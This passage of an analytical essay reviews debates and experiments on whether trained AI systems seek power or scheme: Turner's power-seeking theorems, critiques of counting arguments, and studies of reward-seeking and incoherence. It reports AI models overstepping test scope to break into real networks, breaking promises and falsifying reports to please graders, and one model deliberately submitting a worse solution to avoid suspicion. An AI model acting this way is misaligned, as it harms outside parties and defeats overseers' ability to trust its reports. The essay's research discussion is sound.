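Zack Davis, another commenter, gave the essay a grudging +9 in a forum review, then cut the score to +1 after reading Byrnes. But he still defends a narrower version of its point. The online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* say that an AI might steer towards something it wasn't trained for "because there are many ways to perform well in training". Davis asks why this argument wouldn't also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and chatbots. Language models even follow instructions in other languages after instruction training only in English.

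Davis compares it to a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. You can be confident that the coin's bias is close to 0.6, even though nearly all possible guesses about it are wrong. He thinks people who want to stop the development of superintelligence should use better arguments, and he is surely right about that. He doesn't conclude that alignment is easy or that humanity will survive.

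### Turner's count of reward functions

The power-seeking theorems are based on counting reward functions rather than schemers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines which actions are best for most of the reward functions an agent might have. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and then choose one of three outcomes, A, B or C. It cares only about where it ends up, and it always makes the best choice. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four possible endings, using each reward once. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent stays on in the other 18.

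The general proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown is best in an assignment, swapping shutdown's reward with A's gives an assignment in which the agent stays on and goes to A. Swapping with B or C works the same way, so each assignment that favours shutdown gives three that favour staying on, and no two assignments that favour shutdown give the same one. If n outcomes are available only to an agent that stays on, the share of assignments that favour staying on is n/(n + 1). With 999 outcomes, that is 99.9%.

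Turner and colleagues also give power an exact definition:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the current state s, V* is the highest total reward the agent can get from there, γ is the weight it gives to later rewards (between 0 and 1), and E is an average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent has a power of 1/2 once it has shut down. While it can still choose between A, B and C, it has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers. So staying on gives the agent more power, and it is also the best choice for most reward functions.

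The result also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. Turner's forum post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes a similar game in which the agent can eat candy now or wait and choose between chocolate and a hug. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Two-thirds of reward functions make an agent that cares a lot about the future wait, compared with half for an agent that cares only about the next step.

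The theorem therefore assumes an optimal agent. To turn it into a prediction about a real system, we also have to assume that no reward assignment is much likelier than another, and nothing in the proof supports that. Suppose that in the toy case each of the six assignments that favour shutdown is w times as likely as each of the others. The probability that the agent shuts down is then

6w/(6w + 18) = w/(w + 3)

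This is 25% with w = 1 and 97% with w = 100, although the count is still 18 to 6. Turner and colleagues knew about this problem, and noted that some assignments might be more likely in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They require only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. They illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards will get it out. A better explorer, Go-Explore, can learn to fetch items from elsewhere, and which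 items it fetches depends on the rewards. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that most reward settings will therefore eventually train agents that seek power. Dropping optimality makes the theorem apply to many more systems, but "most" still refers to a count of settings.

Thorstad shows how much the count depends on how the problem is set up. If the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave, the theorem favours entering Dreamland. In the toy case, if Dreamland had 999 possible endings and the outside world had three, the agent would prefer Dreamland under 99.7% of assignments. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, but then its rewards can't be treated as randomly shuffled, and the original argument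 has the same problem. Thorstad adds that if he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the road, he could rob, blackmail or murder her. Each crime added to the list increases the number of shuffled value systems that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

This is a convincing objection to the count. Thorstad also thinks that an imperfectly trained superintelligent system would reliably learn that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting itself down. This claim about what training makes more likely needs evidence as much as the pessimists' claim does.

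### How Turner changed his mind

On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of his post on the theorems. He still thought the post was beautiful and its narrow technical claims were correct, but he now called it "practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that it treated reward as what a trained agent wants, which he considered badly unrealistic. At that point he still recommended his paper with Tadepalli as a more realistic treatment.

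In the same year he argued about this with Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind. She and Janos Kramar had extended the theorems to trained agents. They assumed that an agent learns a goal at random from all those that fit its behaviour in training. If it then faces a choice about shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, the rewards it assigns to the new states can be swapped freely, because its training doesn't limit them. Again, more of the possible goals favour staying on than shutting down.

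Turner thought the random draw was the mistake, and an experiment supported him. A network had learned to steer a mouse through mazes to some cheese, which in training was always in the five-by-five area of squares at the top right. Countless goals fit that training, such as reaching the cheese in every training maze and the bottom-left square in every other maze. If the network's goal had been drawn at random from these, it would almost certainly not have looked for cheese or gone to the top right in new mazes. Before seeing how the network behaved, Turner correctly predicted that it would tend to go to the top-right corner and would look for cheese more strongly once it got there, because reward had strengthened those tendencies.

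Krakovna agreed that her assumption couldn't predict how a network would generalise, but said it could still predict power-seeking. She thought Turner's "motivations" were goals that fit training, if goals are defined broadly enough, and she expected a system that pursued them in new situations to seek some power too. She also complained that he hadn't defined his terms. Turner conceded that he had mixed up two questions, whether power-seeking follows from her assumptions and whether those assumptions are likely to hold, and said his objection concerned the second. He still thought the probability of power-seeking was reasonably large.

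The maze is good evidence that training is much more likely to produce some of the goals that fit the data than others. It doesn't show whether this bias makes power-seeking more or less likely, since the mouse never had a chance to avoid shutdown.

By March 2024 Turner no longer considered either paper evidence about trained networks. In a memo inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, he cited both papers as proof that he was "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He also said he had wasted thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems because of the idea that RL produces reward-maximisers. He didn't retract the proofs. He thought a counting argument could still work if someone estimated how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming, but Hubinger agreed that nobody knows how to do this calculation.

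### From a failed argument to a low probability

Turner's conclusion is narrower than Belrose and Pope's. He says the counting arguments provide roughly no evidence that language models will start to scheme after ordinary pretraining and light training on human feedback. Without those arguments, he thinks scheming is much less likely, but he says he is not arguing that alignment is easy. Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% or less. To justify an estimate that low, they need to do more than refute the counting arguments; they also need evidence against scheming, or at least a good reason to start from a very low probability.

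They briefly offer a few pieces of evidence. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue that it could escape. This evidence is relevant, but it seems too weak to support the 0.1% figure. Language models already change their answers completely when someone adds the word "not" to a question, and a model that writes out its reasoning can follow a long chain of steps even if each pass through the network is shallow.

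Some reasons to worry about scheming don't depend on counting possible goals. Hubinger points out that people under selection pressure, such as job applicants and politicians, often misrepresent their motives to get ahead. He thinks this is enough to take the scheming hypothesis seriously, but not enough to make it likely. Turner would reply that people already have the strategic, goal-directed reasoning this requires, and that the dispute is about whether AIs will develop it.

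Hubinger thinks deception is unlikely in a model that has only learned to predict text. He worries mainly about what comes after, including training that directly rewards a system for achieving goals. Turner's memo excludes AIs that people deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous, though he did worry about people turning models into agents and telling them to carry out large projects. Developers now do both, so the systems he left out of his argument are among the ones that matter most.

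## Whether doing hard tasks requires goal-directedness

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks is enough to make it goal-directed. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses "wanting" to describe patterns of behaviour, not feelings. A chess program wants to win in this sense because it keeps finding moves that lead towards a win whatever its opponent does. They argue that hard tasks often go in unexpected ways, so a system that does them reliably has to keep working towards the result when its first approach fails. Training strengthens whatever led to success, and persistence and finding ways round obstacles help with nearly every task. They conclude that training produces a system that behaves as if it wants things, even though nobody intended it to.

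One of their examples is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret piece of text, but the target had failed to start. The model then found a weakness in the test setup and used it to restart the target in a way that revealed the text.

This argument doesn't rely on counting possible goals, so the objections to counting don't apply to it. It also shares Pope's starting premise that reward strengthens the habits that led to it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the most widely useful habits to prevail.

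Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a related argument about plans in 2023. Suppose you drew a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely, and knew only that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability. His example is fast whole-brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Bensinger thinks carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. He thinks the danger comes from the task, even if the plan's author doesn't dislike people, because gathering resources and removing obstacles help with almost any project that ambitious.

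Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said, much as Pope does, that real models are psychologically messier than the single-minded agents of theory. A critic on LessWrong replied that an AI with no tendency to seek power won't be powerful enough for the most ambitious jobs, and that if somebody does build such an AI, somebody else can build a stronger one that does seek power. A defender of Amodei answered that a programming agent could understand that world domination would improve its chances of finishing the software and still write the software, because training had shaped it to write code. That seems right for ordinary programming. It doesn't address the point about competitors, but that point, like Byrnes's earlier one, is about what people will choose to build.

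### Pope's exchanges with Yudkowsky and Soares

Pope and Yudkowsky have argued directly but settled little. When Pope published his reply to the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky commented that it was long and asked for its strongest point. Pope picked a passage about whether current AIs improve themselves. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope said this reading had never occurred to him, because he wouldn't compare a person's lifetime of learning with a single run of a finished model. He added the correction to his essay and explained why he still disagreed.

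Yudkowsky also objected that Pope had chosen to criticize an unscripted podcast for a lay audience, and suggested that he respond to an item from *A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. Pope had done so seven months earlier, in a post that drew less than 5% as many comments as the new one got in a day.

Soares's *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) has more substance, although he had only skimmed Belrose and Pope's essay. He expects an AI to work out easily what people want, and to care about things that match those wants in a narrow range of situations, but he thinks the match will fail as the AI becomes more capable. For example, an AI might be trained on a record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it thinks just as he did. In the AI's position, von Neumann might well notice that he wasn't human and that strangers were trying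 to use him, and decide to work out his own motives before helping them. So an AI that perfectly copied someone's habits of thought could still act quite differently from that person if its motives were different.

Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay. When he and Belrose called AIs "white boxes", they meant that gradient descent gives control over a network's weights. Soares thought they meant research into how networks work inside. Pope is right, but the von Neumann example doesn't depend on this misreading. The example's weakness is that it assumes the AI has copied the thinking but not the motives, and Pope doubts that training would separate the two.

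### Most goals or most plans

In early 2026, Turner answered the claim that the danger lies in plans themselves, which he called success-conditioned convergence. It holds that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. Turner thinks both need assumptions about "AI psychology", meaning anything that affects how the AI works out its next action. Bensinger's random draw, which favours shorter plans and discards those that fail, is itself one way of selecting plans, and an AI that hated lying would select them differently.

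Turner illustrates this with the "alignment tax", the chance of success that an AI gives up by staying safe. If S(p) is the probability that plan p succeeds, then

tax = max S(p) over all plans − max S(p) over safe plans

Suppose the best plan overall would succeed 90% of the time and the best safe plan 80%, so the tax is 10 percentage points. The world determines the size of the tax, but not whether the AI accepts it. If the AI subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any dangerous plan, it chooses the safe one whenever λ is more than 0.1. If no safe plan can succeed, the danger does come from the task, but Turner doesn't think Bensinger believes this about brain emulation.

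One commenter replied with an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door. Shutting the door won't trap nearly all the gas on one side, and a good explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles have nearly all of them there. You could in principle trap them by tracking every particle and moving the door at exactly the right moments, but the explanation is still good. In the same way, the abundance of dangerous plans might explain why a real AI's plan turned out to be dangerous, even though a different AI could have chosen a better one.

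The commenter claimed only that Turner hadn't shown the two cases to be different. That is a fair complaint, since saying "it depends on the AI" doesn't show that disaster is unlikely. But developers repeatedly reward some plans and penalise others, while nobody rewards gas particles for going to the left. The number of dangerous plans is a poor guide to what that process produces unless we know what the developers reward.

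Turner accepts that someone might defend the weaker claim that optimising hard for success produces, by default, an AI that selects dangerous plans, largely because there are so many such plans. In the example, training that rewards only success favours the 90% plan and so pushes λ towards zero. Graders who penalise the dangerous steps they notice push λ up. If they catch only some of those steps, the AI might learn to avoid getting caught. This claim is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book, and experiments on trained systems can test it.

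### Whether a goal for one project is enough

*Context-dependent consequentialism* (2024) is an unfinished dialogue between the alignment researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott. They agree that a highly capable AI will be goal-directed, at least in the weak sense. They imagine an AI that can carry out a six-month machine-learning project, and ask whether it would try to take over other people's processors if it ran short of computing power.

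MacDermott thinks it might not, even if it knew how. A system could search many moves ahead in chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, so it needn't apply its planning to everything it knows. If it learned from human researchers, it might combine their tactics in new ways without ever considering theft. He also imagines training a model to favour one scientist's style of research. He expects it would overlook some effective strategies because it never considered them, not because it had weighed them against a goal.

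Gillen replies that research consists largely of noticing what you lack and finding a way to get it. An AI that makes new discoveries must have learned this habit in thousands of situations, and he sees no reason it wouldn't also apply to getting processors. He says he could find more than ten parts of any truly novel project that differ more from the training data than getting processors does. MacDermott had no refutation. Gillen also expects narrow habits to fade. For example, after six months, an AI with a particular research style might notice that it never has certain kinds of ideas and start practising having them.

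MacDermott's best reply is that a general habit of looking for knowledge still depends on how the system stores that knowledge. Some language models, for example, can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, can't name her son. Gillen grants that many things besides goals influence behaviour, but he expects a capable planner to override any that get in its way. They barely discussed whether such an AI would change itself after reflecting on its habits.

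Gillen makes a good case that the AI could find the plan, but a weaker case that it would carry the plan out. Scientists who run out of equipment mostly apply for a grant, for a reason similar to why Thorstad leaves the bank alone. An AI could learn this restraint too, but the restraint would have to last through months of pressure on a problem where abandoning it would help.

So a goal that lasts only as long as the project is enough to create some of the danger, though not enough for a takeover planned years ahead. As people assign longer tasks, they are less protected by AIs being goal-directed only in the weak sense.

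### Models that try to please the grader

Turner's main complaint about his own theorems was that they assume a trained agent wants reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested something close to this assumption on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one RL run, without safety training. A model that wants to please its grader usually behaves like one that wants to do what its developers intended. To tell them apart, the researchers made the model believe that its grader and developers disagreed.

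They did this by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one coding style and the company's leadership another, and a second copy learned the reverse. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses the grader's supposed favourite, and R₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, the measure is

Δ = log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

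A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with the leadership, users or European law. Gaps between those other authorities changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

The researchers then did the same with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so Δ grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar pattern.

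These results count against the idea that RL only builds habits unrelated to reward. But Højmark and colleagues also say that reward-seeking can depend on context, so a model might think about graders while coding but not in ordinary conversation. That fits shard theory quite well, with pleasing the grader as one unusually broad shard. Using the same method, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL.

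Varied training might explain why some models seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, describes mathematically how traits spread during RL. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 successful attempts are spread evenly across 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced about 100 times. With 100 environments, that falls to about 10. Working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL*, which explores a toy model of the same process, adds that enough variety can make reward-seeking outcompete other strategies even if it starts out very rare.

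This is awkward for Pope, who recommended broad training as a way to give an AI many ordinary values. Broad training might still do so if the grader rewards the right things, but it also gives the AI more practice at satisfying graders.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives Pope more support. It uses the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes under selection:

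Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the strength of a trait in one of the model's outputs, w is how strongly training favours that output, and a bar means an average. The first term covers selection among outputs, and the second covers changes in the trait itself. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps. They measured features at the network's twelfth layer and adjusted only later layers, which made the second term zero. A feature's correlation with reward at the start was associated with whether it became more or less common, though the size of the change varied. As Pope says, reward strengthened what happened to accompany success, which could include traits that nobody wants.

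None of these results shows that a model is scheming. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that very different motives could all produce behaviour that RL favours, so high scores alone can't settle the matter. A comment on the piece argues that an AI that cares about its score would probably behave much the same after training, and that its unwanted aims would be more limited than a schemer's. This is somewhat reassuring as long as graders are present and hard to fool.

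### Consistent preferences and inconsistent mistakes

A system that pursues one goal everywhere should at least have consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some noise, so that the probability of preferring x to y is

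P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula fitted larger models better. They also rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, with the estimated probability of such a cycle falling below 1% in the largest.

This supports the pessimists' expectation that a jumble of tendencies will become more coherent as AI improves. However, the models were only answering questions, and a model could rank options consistently without trying to bring any of them about.

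*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, points the other way. They gave models the same problem many times and split their errors into bias, which is the same mistake repeated, and variance, which is different mistakes on different attempts. They define

incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance)

Models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions, whereas a model that capably pursued the wrong goal should make mostly consistent errors. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones. The researchers therefore expect some failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a hidden aim.

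That supports Pope's doubts about step 2 of the power-seeking argument, but incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a model becomes more accurate and varies less. For example, a model with an error of 40, of which 10 is variance, has an incoherence of 25%. A better model with an error of 10, of which 5 is variance, has an incoherence of 50%. We also learn little from a model's mistakes about what it is steering towards when it succeeds.

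### Break-ins during security tests

The most direct evidence about hard tasks comes from models that broke into real computers while trying to complete an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. In each, testers told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. The models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

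It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That suggests such behaviour is rare across Anthropic's testing and training, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no similar opportunity.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a better idea of how often this happens when there is an opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. This time the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet. In nine runs, about one in five, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

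These incidents look a lot like the o1 case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, except that outsiders were affected. They support the claim that training for success can make models persist past limits their developers wanted. Weak goal-directedness was enough for this. The incidents are still partly consistent with Pope's view, because the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". None of these requires the model to have a goal of its own.

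Evidence of power-seeking for such a goal would be different: for instance, a model might keep its access after finishing the exercise, or gather resources across unrelated tasks and hide them from its developers. Concealment alone isn't enough to show this kind of power-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The model was being deceptive, but it could have been doing so only to get a good score on that one task.
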